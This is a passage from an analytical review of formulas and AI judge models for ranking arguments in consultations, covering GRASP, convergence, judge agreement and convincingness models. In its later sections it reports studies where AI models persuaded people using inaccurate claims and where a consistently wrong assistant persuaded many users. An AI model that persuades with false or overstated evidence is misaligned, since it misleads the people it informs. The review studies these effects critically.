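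The bounds are strict. Even in the four-argument graph, they limit α and β to 0.25, but the example uses α = 1 and β = 0.5. In the stop-and-frisk debate, GPT-5.2 Chat's scores for the ten attacks on the argument for warrants add up to 4.22, so α could be at most about 0.06. α = 1 would satisfy the bound only if no argument in the debate had incoming attacks adding up to more than 0.25.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers the worst case and that GRASP may settle even outside the theorem's bounds, as it does in the four-argument example. But it doesn't settle in a hypothetical debate with ten arguments on each side, where every argument attacks all the opposing ones and none of its allies. One side's attacks all score 0.41 and the other's all score 0.40. At the main settings, the two sides stay close for a few rounds. Then the side with the slightly stronger attacks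 pulls away, because its arguments weaken their attackers and collect bonuses for defending one another. After ten rounds, its arguments are above 50 and still growing, while the opposing arguments are below 0.1.

An irrelevant argument added to this debate would keep its score of 1 and rank eleventh of 21, below every argument on one side and above every argument on the other. The h-categoriser would give the two sides almost equal scores, about 0.39 each.

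This graph is artificially tidy. Some judge models freely score attacks between allies, which can limit the growth, and the scores did settle in the one debate that Misra and colleagues traced round by round. Still, the example shows why the theorem's bounds matter. If the scores don't converge, they depend on when the calculation stops, so an organiser would need to publish the stopping rule and report whether each debate met it.

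Damping doesn't guarantee convergence, though it can stop some oscillations from growing. For example, repeatedly multiplying a number by −1.5 makes it swing ever further from 0, but averaging each result with the previous value multiplies the number by −0.25 instead, so it converges. This contradicts a remark by Misra and colleagues, who introduce damping partly to guarantee convergence but say it can never turn an update that isn't a contraction into one that is. Damping can't stop steady growth in one direction, which is what happens in the debate with ten arguments on each side.

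### A test on small graphs

Some comparisons seem clear in a small artificial graph, unlike in a real debate. Misra and colleagues built graphs of four to six arguments in four patterns. Chains test whether a counter-attack restores the argument it protects. In forks, several arguments attack one target. Diamonds combine parallel attacks with replies that converge, and in the last pattern only one of several attackers gets a reply. They also built random graphs of 20 arguments without cycles.

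For each graph, they derived pairs in which one argument should outrank another. For example, in a chain where C attacks B and B attacks A, C defends A, so A should outrank B. In the random graphs, the only requirement was that unattacked arguments should not rank below attacked ones. They then counted how often each formula broke a requirement, treating ties as breaches.

| Formula | Requirements broken |
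|---|---|
| GRASP with D = W² | 0.3% |
| Attack and defence totals, without repeated updates | 4.2% |
| GRASP with β = 0 | 7.1% |
| GRASP, counting attacks in return as defence | 16.3% |
| GRASP with D = W⁴, which counts only longer chains of defence | 22.0% |
| One-step h-categoriser | 22.8% |
| Strongest single attack only | 29.0% |

Comparing 0.3% with 22.8% overstates GRASP's advantage over the h-categoriser. The test used a one-step shortcut for the h-categoriser that ignores how strong the attackers are. In a full-strength chain, the shortcut gives a defended argument and its attacker 0.5 each, and the tie counts against it. The row with β at 0 is effectively the real h-categoriser, so the fairer comparison is between 0.3% and 7.1%.

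The requirements also come from structural sufficiency, which treats an attack on an attacker as defence. D = W² measures this kind of defence, so the test mostly checks whether GRASP does what its designers intended. That is worth checking, and the poor results for other versions of D show that GRASP could have failed. But the score gives no reason for confidence in GRASP to someone who rejects this definition of defence.

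Some of the requirements are debatable when attacks differ in strength. In the four-argument chain, a2 defends a3 against a4, so under the requirements a3 should outrank a4. GRASP ranks a4 higher because the defence is weak, which seems better.

GRASP's strong result is also hard to explain if the test used the main settings. With β at 0.6, an attacked argument can score above 1 and so outrank every unattacked one. A random graph of 20 arguments should offer many opportunities for this. Misra and colleagues give no separate settings for the test, but a smaller β would help explain the result.

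### Choosing a formula

The choice of formula can completely change the order of the arguments, as a four-argument example from Libman and colleagues shows. One argument has by far the highest initial weight, 0.92, but it attacks itself and the other three attack it too. It ranks first under a formula that counts only the strongest attacker, second under the h-categoriser, which adds the attackers up, and last under a formula that gives extra weight to the number of attackers.

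Each formula reflects a view that people hold about debate. Someone who thinks an argument is only as good as its answer to the best objection would choose the first. Someone who thinks many modest doubts should add up would prefer one of the others. In a consultation, using the third would make it especially important to merge duplicates.

Formulas that include support also give different scores for the same claim. Alfano and colleagues apply several to a small debate about AI and jobs, where a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, the quadratic energy formula gives 0.37 and an Euler-based one gives 0.41. They also report 0.62 for a fourth formula, modelled on neural networks, but its equation gives 0.35.

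Civit and colleagues measured how often such differences change a decision. They generated 30,000 random combinations of user priorities and settings for the feeding robot and recorded which pace each formula selected. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based formula agreed in 96% to 98% of cases. DF-QuAD disagreed with each of them in 15% to 19% of cases, although there were only two options and the graph never changed.

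They advise matching the formula to the purpose. DF-QuAD suits decisions in which one very strong argument should determine the outcome, such as some safety questions. Quadratic energy responds more smoothly, and the Euler-based formula protects arguments that the user considers non-negotiable. This advice is easier to apply to one patient than to a public consultation, where people may disagree about the purpose as well as the arguments.

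A published formula lets participants see which of these views an organiser has adopted, but it does not show that the choice was fair. An organiser who had already seen the scores in the four-argument example could put either a1 or a4 in second place by setting β above or below 0.32, and either ranking would pass an audit of the arithmetic. Fixing the formula and its settings before scoring starts would prevent this.

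## Whether structural rankings are stable, and what they reward

If an organiser publishes a formula in advance, participants know how the attack scores will be combined, but the scores still come from a judge model. If another judge would have ranked the arguments very differently, participants have reason to distrust the result, even if the organiser documents the arithmetic well.

### How far the judges agree

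Misra and colleagues computed a GRASP ranking from each of their six judges' attack matrices and compared every two rankings. Kendall's tau averaged 0.623 in the pools and 0.626 in the debates. On average, two judges' GRASP rankings therefore put about 81% of pairs of arguments in the same order, compared with about two-thirds when the judges ranked the arguments directly. In a pool of 40 arguments, two GRASP rankings still differed on roughly 147 of the 780 pairs.

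The judge furthest from the consensus also disagreed with it less under GRASP. That judge ordered an average of 204 pairs differently per pool and 49 per debate with direct ranking, compared with 116 and 27 with GRASP. Misra and colleagues call this roughly twice as close, although 1.8 times is more accurate.

Agreement about the top of the list improved less. In the pools, two judges' top threes shared 1.5 arguments on average, up from 1.2, and their top fives shared 2.9, up from 2.1. If an organiser switched judges, about two of the five arguments on a participant's slate would still change.

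The settings seem to have little effect on agreement. With β at 0.25 and γ at 0.6, tau across all 300 pools and debates was 0.624, almost exactly the same as at the main settings. This is reassuring, but it doesn't help in choosing β. In the four-argument example, the same change in β swaps the second and third arguments, yet judges who supplied that graph would agree with each other at either setting.

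### Where the agreement comes from

GRASP's rankings are very close to a simple sort of the arguments from least to most total incoming attack, which is an argument's column total in the attack matrix. Misra and colleagues compared GRASP's rankings with these totals and found a rank correlation of −0.955 in the pools and −0.960 in the debates, so the arguments with the lowest totals nearly always came first.

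One variant of GRASP follows the column totals even more closely. It divides all the attack scores in a debate by the same number before applying the formula. Dividing by 10, for example, makes every attack 10 times smaller but every defence 100 times smaller, because a defence is the product of two attack scores. With a large enough divisor, defence hardly matters, all the strengths stay close to 1, and the order depends almost entirely on the column totals.

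| Pools / debates | GRASP | Rescaled variant |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with total incoming attack | −0.955 / −0.960 | −1.000 / −0.998 |
| Tau between judges | 0.623 / 0.626 | 0.604 / 0.607 |
| Top-three overlap | 51% / 49% | 53% / 53% |
| Top-five overlap | 57% / 62% | 59% / 63% |
| Pairs on which the most deviant judge differs from consensus | 116 / 27 | 124 / 29 |

The rescaled variant achieves about 93% of GRASP's gain in tau over direct ranking, and its judges agree slightly more about the top of the list. Adding up many small scores therefore appears to explain nearly all of the improvement. Misra and colleagues credit "explicit structural aggregation", which is accurate if summing a column of scores counts as structural, but the repeated updates and the defence bonus contribute very little to agreement.

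Totals can agree well even if the individual scores are mostly noise, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose the scores for two different attacks on the same argument have a correlation of only 0.08, whether they come from one judge or two. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two judges' totals of 39 such scores would have a correlation of 0.77, which is about what the rescaled variant achieves. The real correlation between individual scores is probably higher than 0.08.

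Another possible source of agreement is the side each argument is on. Every pool has 20 arguments for the motion and 20 against. If two judges agreed only that one side's arguments were more open to attack, and ordered the arguments within each side at random, they would still agree on all 400 pairs that cross sides and on about half of the other 380, which gives a tau of about 0.51. In all five of the examples that Misra and colleagues present, the argument GRASP puts at or near the top supports the motion. Five hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but Misra and colleagues could easily compute agreement within each side from their existing matrices, and they don't report it.

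An organiser who mainly wants reproducible rankings could therefore rank arguments by total incoming attack, which always converges and which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. The reason to prefer GRASP would be that it accounts for defence, but the agreement figures hardly test that.

Adding up attack scores is also a choice to let many weak attacks outweigh a strong one. An argument with one attack of 1.0, a complete refutation, ranks higher than an argument with fifteen attacks of 0.1, because its total is lower. Doder, Amgoud and Vesic, in *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, call this compensation, and define its degree by how weak the attacks are and how many of them offset a strong one. Some StructDebate judges gave a positive score to nearly every pair, so the many weak attacks could easily outweigh the few strong ones in a sum.

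### Agreement is not validity

A high tau doesn't show that a ranking is useful, since ranking arguments by word count would give every pair of judges a tau of 1. A single judge can also be consistent and biased, as Qwen 3 8B was. Norman and colleagues found the same combination in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured one position 62.5% of the time.

The judges agreed less on some specific questions. Misra and colleagues checked which argument each judge's matrix showed as the most heavily attacked. On average, 46% of the judges named the same argument in the pools and 53% did in the debates, or about three of the six. An organiser who told a participant that theirs was the most contested argument in the debate would often have named a different argument if they had used a different judge.

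### Arguments that attract few attacks

If low totals rank highest, the ranking will favour arguments that others have little reason to attack. The GRASP paper gives an example from a pool of arguments on whether to give young people's votes extra weight. The argument is that secure blockchain voting platforms could handle votes of different weights and prevent tampering. It came first in four judges' rankings, second in one and third in another, but no higher than 17th in the same models' direct rankings.

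The argument answers a practical worry about how to count young people's votes, but gives no reason for those votes to count for more. Someone who objects that weighted voting violates political equality isn't objecting to the software, so the objection barely weakens the argument. In GPT-5.2 Chat's matrix, 17 arguments attack it with an average score of 0.17, for a total of only 2.9.

Two of the other examples look similar. In a debate on adding a binding "none of the above" option to ballots, the favoured argument is that modern voting machines could easily include one. Its ten attackers average 0.205. In a pool on editing embryos for non-medical traits, the favoured argument is that permissive countries would lead in biotechnology. Its 21 attackers average 0.17. Misra and colleagues say that such arguments rank highly because of their position in the graph as a whole, but a simpler explanation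 is that they are peripheral to the main dispute.

These arguments may deserve the lower place that direct ranking gives them. A practical point can decide a debate when everyone shares the aim and doubts that it is feasible. But a participant who sees only five arguments about youth-weighted voting would probably expect the first to be about fairness.

Vague arguments have the same advantage. "The council should put residents' wellbeing first" is hard to undermine, whereas "closing the street would cut injuries by a third" invites objections to the figure, its source and its relevance to this street. If participants learn how the ranking works, they will have an incentive to write arguments that are hard to attack. GRASP's defence bonus offsets this advantage only when someone answers the objections to the specific claim strongly enough.

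### Outnumbered arguments

A side with few arguments also does badly, even if its arguments are just as good. Suppose that 5 arguments face 35, every argument attacks all of the opposing ones with a score of 0.4, and allies never attack each other. Under the h-categoriser, which counts only attacks, the strengths of a minority argument (m) and a majority argument (M) satisfy:

m = 1 / (1 + 35 × 0.4 × M)

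M = 1 / (1 + 5 × 0.4 × m)

The solution is about 0.08 for each minority argument and 0.87 for each majority argument. The arguments differ only in how many others are on their side. For a minority argument to face the same total attack as a majority argument, the attacks on it would have to be only one-seventh as strong on average.

GRASP's main settings don't produce a stable answer here. Each majority argument faces fewer attacks and also gets a defence bonus from its 34 allies, because they all attack its attackers. The majority scores start at 1, rise to 5.3, 27 and 266 in the first three rounds, then grow about fifteenfold per round, while the minority scores fall towards 0. After about 260 rounds, the majority scores are too large for standard computer arithmetic. The published code would still run to its limit of 2,000 rounds and return a meaningless order.

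The convergence theorem would guarantee stable scores only if α were at most 1/56 and β at most about 0.009. At these limits, the scores settle at about 1.28 for majority arguments and 0.90 for minority arguments, so every majority argument still ranks above every minority one.

This problem couldn't show up in Misra and colleagues' data because StructDebate has equal numbers of arguments for and against each motion. In real debates, the balance varies. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, collected 2,959 public debates from Kialo. In a tenth of those on a yes-or-no question, claims that help the central proposition outnumber claims that count against it by about two to one or more. Splits as extreme as 35 to 5 occur but are rare.

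A consultation might be more lopsided than Kialo, where the rules forbid duplicates, but a large majority of people may not have a large majority of the distinct arguments. For example, nine hundred supporters of a ban might share six reasons, while a hundred opponents might have five.

### Repeated objections

Duplicate objections add to the total attack on an argument, but their effect on its final score depends on the formula and on whether anyone has answered the objections. In the street debate, C is a reply to the shopkeeper's objection (B), but nobody has answered the warning about side streets (E). The table shows what happens to A, the case for closure, if people submit identical copies of either objection and the judge scores every copy the same way.

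| | A under the h-categoriser | A under GRASP (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each objection | 0.559 | 0.747 |
| 2 copies of B | 0.459 | 0.768 |
| 10 copies of B | 0.189 | 0.824 |
| 2 copies of E | 0.457 | 0.610 |
| 10 copies of E | 0.186 | 0.248 |

Under the h-categoriser, copies of either objection lower A's score, so a campaign can push an argument down the ranking by repeating an objection that someone has already answered. Under GRASP, shopkeepers who repeated the answered objection, B, in a letter-writing campaign would raise the score of A, the argument they oppose. C attacks each copy of B, so each copy earns A another defence bonus, which outweighs the damage the weakened copy does.

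This reversal depends on β. At the published code's default of 0.25, ten copies of B would lower A's score from 0.637 to 0.454.

### Whether people reason this way

The formulas assume that a good reply to an objection at least partly restores the original argument. Researchers call this reinstatement, and several groups have tested whether people judge arguments this way.

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated a 2010 experiment by Rahwan and colleagues that had only 20 participants. The new study recruited 130 people for each of three experiments. In one example, participants read that the power is out, so Claire can't charge her phone. They then read that the TV is playing, so the power is on, and finally that the TV is broken, so it isn't playing. After each step, they rated the first conclusion on a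 seven-point scale.

Ratings averaged 5.61 for the first argument alone and 5.21 after the objection and the reply, so people accepted most of the defence. This small drop falls between the results of the h-categoriser and GRASP for a full-strength chain. The h-categoriser lowers a defended argument's score by a third, while GRASP at its main settings raises it slightly above an unattacked argument's score.

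Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues doubt that the drop supports a general rule that fewer attackers are better. Hearing one objection may make people think of others. Showing all three arguments at once gave similar ratings. Explaining the relevant background first raised the ratings but did not remove the drop. The researchers also question whether findings about how people argue can settle how they should argue.

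A larger study found much less support for reinstatement. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) had 1,048 people in the UK and US rate the strength of three arguments from 1 to 5. In one version, A says that it won't rain today, B points to the clouds, and C replies that clouds of this type don't produce rain. Ratings followed reinstatement if participants rated C at least as high as A, and A higher than B. Across the four groups, only 10.3% to 16.5% of participants did so, compared with the 16% expected from random ratings.

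People more often followed void precedence, the principle that unattacked arguments should rank above attacked ones, at 44.4% to 69.8%. If C has to be rated above both of the others, random ratings would satisfy this principle 24% of the time. On this evidence, GRASP's main settings can violate the principle that people follow more often.

The design may have made reinstatement look worse than it is. A was a claim with no reason behind it, while B offered evidence, so participants could sensibly have rated A as weak whatever happened to B. This would be a problem for the formulas too, since both GRASP and the h-categoriser give every argument the same strength before anyone responds to it.

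The evidence is mixed on whether diagrams help people follow argumentation principles. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, gave 96 participants either text alone or text with a graph, and those who saw the graph followed the principles more often. Petrović and colleagues found no such benefit. In *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2026) found that graphs helped with some principles but not with reinstatement. People also did better on several principles after a short tutorial or when they drew the graph themselves.

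People may also judge arguments as accepted or not, rather than by degree. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, tested twelve graphs of three to eight arguments. Among the rules for choosing accepted sets, Dung's grounded extension and the related CF2 best predicted people's judgements. The study compared only such rules, so it doesn't show that they would predict judgements better than a gradual semantics.

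People's untutored judgements may be poor, so none of this proves that a structural ranking is wrong. But participants are unlikely to find the ranking self-explanatory, so an organiser who publishes the formula should expect to teach them how defence works before they can use it well.

### Learned formulas and argument graphs in decisions

Researchers can fit a formula to data instead of choosing one. Pireaud, David and colleagues did this in *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, using 600 debates in which each participant was a person or GPT-4. Participants had rated their agreement with the topic before and after the debate. A language model turned each debate into a graph of about 27 statements and 26 links, then rated both on qualities such as clarity, certainty and emotional appeal. The researchers trained the formula's parameters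 to predict the final agreement ratings.

The main test was to predict whether a participant moved between being against, neutral and in favour. Always predicting "no change" was right in 61.1% of the test debates. Fixed formulas scored 63% to 64%, and the best learned formula scored 72.2%. Out of only 90 test debates, the best formula was right in 65 and "no change" in 55, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

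The 72.2% is also the best result from hundreds of candidate formulas. When Pireaud and colleagues retrained that formula from ten random starting points, its accuracy averaged 65.0%. The best fixed formula using just one quality for statements and one for links reached 71.1%, also after a search through many combinations. The study doesn't establish that learned formulas beat fixed ones, though they may still prove useful with more data.

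The more basic difficulty for argument ranking is choosing what to train the formula to measure. A formula trained on changes of mind rewards whatever persuades people, including emotional appeal, so it would no longer provide an independent check on persuasiveness. Training a formula to measure how well arguments survive objections would require people to label arguments for that directly, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that such human validation is limited so far.

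*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested whether argument graphs improve a model's decisions. The test used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, such as which side won or whether Wikipedia editors chose to delete an article. Asking a model directly gave 74.4% accuracy. ArgLLM is an existing method in which a model generates arguments for and against the answer and a gradual semantics combines them. It was less accurate, at 65.7% with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

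Their own method was more accurate, at 78.4%. It generates arguments from each speaker's point of view and scores the arguments separately from the links between them. It also starts from another model's direct estimate of the answer. That estimate alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the graph added 1.4 percentage points. With a neutral starting point of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as asking a model directly.

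The graph helped most when the initial estimate was uncertain. When confidence in that estimate was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Han and colleagues also gave a model the same arguments, links, scores and initial estimate and asked it for a verdict. It was right 75.1% of the time, less often than the formula. This is some evidence for leaving the final step to a formula, though predicting who won a debate is a different task from ranking its arguments.

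### Remedies and their costs

Base scores could stop a weak or peripheral argument from starting with the same strength as a central one. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) says there has been little research on how to set these initial strengths in real debates, because earlier work mostly used small, hand-built graphs. An organiser could take them from a model's overall estimate, as Han and colleagues did for the answer being judged. But this reintroduces an opaque verdict at the start of the calculation, and most of the accuracy in their results came from that estimate.

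Participants' votes are a more open source of base scores. Thieyre and colleagues averaged Kialo users' votes, which run from 0 to 4, and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. At least half of the claims had no votes and received the default of 0.5. Averages also hide disagreement. The claim that meat tastes good and gives many people pleasure received 185 votes, of which 66 were 0 and 45 were 4. Its base score is 0.42, close to the default for a claim with no votes. Organised campaigns could also try to skew the votes.

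A relevance filter would remove the complaint about bin collections before anyone scores its attacks, and it needs only one judgement per argument rather than one per pair. However, it might also remove an unusual argument whose relevance depends on local knowledge, leaving whoever sent it unrepresented in the ranking. The organiser would have to publish the rejected arguments and allow appeals. A simple filter would also miss the blockchain argument, because it is clearly about youth-weighted voting. To lower its rank, the judge would have to assess how much it matters to the decision, which is much more contestable than whether it is relevant.

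Merging duplicates deals with repeated objections under either formula. On Kialo, moderators merge claims by hand and delete those that break the rules, which works well but takes labour and gives them considerable discretion. Merging can also erase real differences. Two shopkeepers may make the same objection, one with sales figures and one without, and a reply to the version without figures may not answer the stronger one. Merging also can't help a minority that faces 35 distinct arguments.

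Normalising by side would help in that case. If the formula divided each argument's incoming attack by the number of opposing arguments, all 40 arguments in the example would score about 0.77 under the h-categoriser. But 35 objections that each exposed a different flaw would then count for no more than one objection of average strength. People could also protect an argument by submitting irrelevant statements under the opposing side's name, which would attack nothing and dilute the real objections in the average.

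A less drastic option is to rank each side separately and alternate between them on the slate. Thieyre and colleagues simulated readers who stop partway through a debate and compared the scores they would reach with those from the full debate. For the central claim and its direct replies, the scores matched best when readers went through the debate level by level, alternating arguments for and against. In that order, they could recover the full debate's ranking of these arguments after reading 17% to 50% of the debate, depending on the formula. Reading in chronological order did worse, partly because a debate's creator tends to add supporting arguments first.

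Alternating between sides gives a side with 5 arguments as much room at the top as a side with 35, which supporters of the larger side may consider unfair. It also requires someone to assign every argument to a side. That is easy when the question is whether to close a street on Saturdays, but Bowling Green's residents proposed thousands of ideas for their city, and most had no opposing side.

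## Models that predict which arguments convince people

A convincingness model predicts whether people will find an argument persuasive, which a structural ranking ignores by design. To build one, researchers first ask people to judge a sample of arguments. A statistical model then turns those judgements into scores, and a language model learns to predict how people would judge new arguments.

### From choices to scores

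Raters can score each argument on a scale or choose the better of two. Choosing is easier and gives more consistent data, according to Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, because nobody has to decide what a 3 out of 5 means. A common way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument i a positive strength γ(i) and assumes that

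P(i is preferred to j) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j))

Suppose 40 residents compare the shopkeeper's objection with the customer survey, and 30 find the objection more convincing. If the survey has a strength of 1, the objection must have a strength of 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Another 30 residents compare the accident report with the survey, and 20 prefer the report, so its strength is 2. Nobody has compared the objection with the report, but the model predicts that 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, would prefer the objection. Raters therefore don't have to judge all 780 pairs in a pool of 40 arguments.

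Real choices rarely fit one set of strengths exactly, so software estimates the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as one win for each argument.

The formula assumes that an argument has the same strength whichever argument it is compared with and whoever reads it. If parents prefer the accident report and shop owners prefer the objection, the scores will depend on how many of each group took part.

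For the last step, an organiser can ask a language model which argument people would prefer, or train one on the human data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far each person's opinion would move. The trained model was then used to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies from other chatbots. This made open-source Llama models more persuasive by 2.3 percentage points and commercial models by about 0.6, so the predictions were good enough to be useful.

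### The human data

Early studies mostly used votes on whole debates. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) predicted the audience's winner in 118 Oxford-style debates with 74% accuracy from content and style together, and 66% from style alone. A much larger collection of debates comes from Debate.org, where two people argued in rounds and visitors voted on who had made the more convincing arguments.

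Starting in 2016, researchers also published datasets of single arguments. One of them, Webis-ArgQuality-20, contains 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, judged separately on logic, rhetoric and contribution to resolving the disagreement. IBM-ArgQ-30k gives each argument a score from 0 to 1, based on the share of raters who judged it favourably. For longer texts, IBM's Project Debater team had 15 people rate each of several hundred debate speeches.

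### How well models predict the judgements

Models are good at telling a strong argument from a weak one but poor at separating two of similar strength. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested Google's Gemma-4 31B on 15,000 pairs of arguments from IBM-ArgQ-30k, showing it each pair in both orders. The model picked the same argument both times for 89% of pairs, and its choice matched the human favourite in 80.4% of those. Choosing at random for the remaining pairs would bring overall agreement to about 77%. The model's consistent choices matched the human favourite in 95% of pairs whose human scores differed by more than 0.75, but in only 57% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.25 or less. Selecting a slate requires choosing among the arguments near the top, where many differences are probably small.

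Results on Webis-ArgQuality-20 were weaker. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, and the best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, produced a ranking with a tau of 0.327 against the human one. With ties allowed, it matched 53% of the individual judgements, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 47%. They also report a kappa of 0.493, but random guesses scored 0.286 on the same measure, when they should score about 0. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

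People often disagree about which arguments are persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging the same pair of arguments agreed only 56% of the time. A model matched the majority judgment 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the average rater. The 65% figure is the fairer comparison for the model because a majority is easier to match than a single person.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 of the Project Debater speeches. The best models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. These models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches by the old GPT-2 model about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points below the human average. The strongest judges also preferred new speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of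 expert human debaters, but no people rated the new speeches, so this could be a preference shared among the models.

### Whose judgements, and what sways them

A convincingness model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the data, often online crowd workers. An organiser who uses one to rank consultation responses assumes that residents or officials share those preferences.

Some evidence suggests that group preferences are stable. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had 3,234 people in the UK compare excerpts from political debates, and used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the 22 debaters by appeal. Individual raters agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. But the ranking from left-leaning raters alone ordered only 7 of the 231 pairs of debaters differently from the overall ranking, and the ranking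 from right-leaning raters ordered 25 differently. The left-leaning ranking matches the overall one partly because left-leaning raters supplied about half of the judgements.

This doesn't show that people on the left and right find the same political arguments convincing, because both excerpts in every comparison argued from the same political side. Raters could not favour one for supporting their own side. In a consultation, people compare arguments for and against a proposal, and many will find the arguments for their own side more convincing.

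Measuring opinions before and after people hear an argument helps to account for the views they already held. Intelligence Squared, a debating series, polls its audience before and after each debate, and the team that gains more support wins. Potash and Rumshisky (2017) describe this as a natural way to allow for an audience's initial bias and for positions that are harder to defend. The results still depend on who is in the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

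Longer messages can also be more persuasive, mainly because they have room for more information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems moved opinions 4.1 points further than elite debaters who had trained against them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and about 51 words per message, down from nearly 300.

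*Just the Facts* (2026) found that halving the length of an AI's replies made no detectable difference to how far it reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The shortened conversations still contained 588 of the AI's words on average, so extra length may stop helping once the AI has given the main facts. Only a version told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument did credibly worse. Models seem to respond to the number of arguments. When Suttle and Lillis had 20 models judge legal cases, the number of arguments an advocate made predicted success with 12 of them.

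Style also matters. Three people who ranked machine-written arguments for *ARGUS* (2026) dismissed some as "correct but rigid" and preferred analogies and vivid narration. In *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion*, Li, Durmus and Cardie (2020) found that the more convincing side on Debate.org used more personal testimony.

### Appeal and formal debate

Robinson and colleagues also compared appeal with success under formal rules. Their platform, Persuasio, hosted 192 text debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Some set-ups split the work among several agents, and some of those could also look up example arguments.

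The rules let a debater make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, concede or retract. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own, and unfinished debates counted as draws. The wins and losses produced a "logical" ranking. For the ranking by appeal, seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of four-turn excerpts, giving 9,702 comparisons.

The nine model set-ups took the top nine places for appeal. In the logical ranking, a student came first and the two most appealing models came 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are better at sounding good than at arguing well. They write that humans held six of the top ten logical places, but their table shows five.

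Their table also shows that the models did better than the students on both measures, with an average place of 8th in the logical ranking against the students' 14th. Splitting the pairs of debaters by type shows more clearly how far the two rankings agree.

| Pairs of debaters | Same order in both rankings |
|---|---|
| A model and a student | 90 of 117 |
| Two students | 39 of 78 |
| Two models | 14 of 36 |

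The two rankings agree mainly because models tended to beat students on both. Among the students, appeal did not predict who did better under the rules, and among the models the relationship was slightly negative. The lack of a positive relationship within either group is more striking than the models taking all of the top nine places. But each student took part in only five or six debates, so their results are mostly luck, which alone could hide a real connection.

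The name "logical" also overstates what the measure captures. A model lost only when it conceded, not when an independent judge ruled against it, so a model that never conceded could avoid defeat indefinitely, even with poor arguments. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they concede. The study shows that appealing debaters are not always the ones who hold out, but it does not show that their reasoning is worse.

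### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments that check facts provide better evidence that persuasive arguments can be unsound. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly using a model whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt. But with this strategy, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other strategies. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness also reduced the Llama models' accuracy, by 2.2 percentage points.

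The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no added effect after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and models make more mistakes when they supply a lot of it. A convincingness model trained on such responses would learn to give higher scores to arguments that look well supported.

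People also struggle to tell good advice from bad without feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with an AI assistant. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The questions were deliberately hard, so people may do better on familiar subjects. However, someone reading a consultation rarely finds out in time which arguments were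 sound.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to write better arguments about moral dilemmas, using its own judgements of which arguments were best. Before training, these judgements matched people's on 78.5% of the pairs that the model judged consistently. Training made its writing more decisive: it used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A model that agrees with people about existing arguments can therefore be a poor guide for writing new ones, which is a concern if participants learn what a convincingness model rewards.

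Appeal and soundness can still be related. In the conspiracy experiments, evidence and reasoned counterargument made the AI persuasive and moved people towards the truth.

### The test on Debate.org votes

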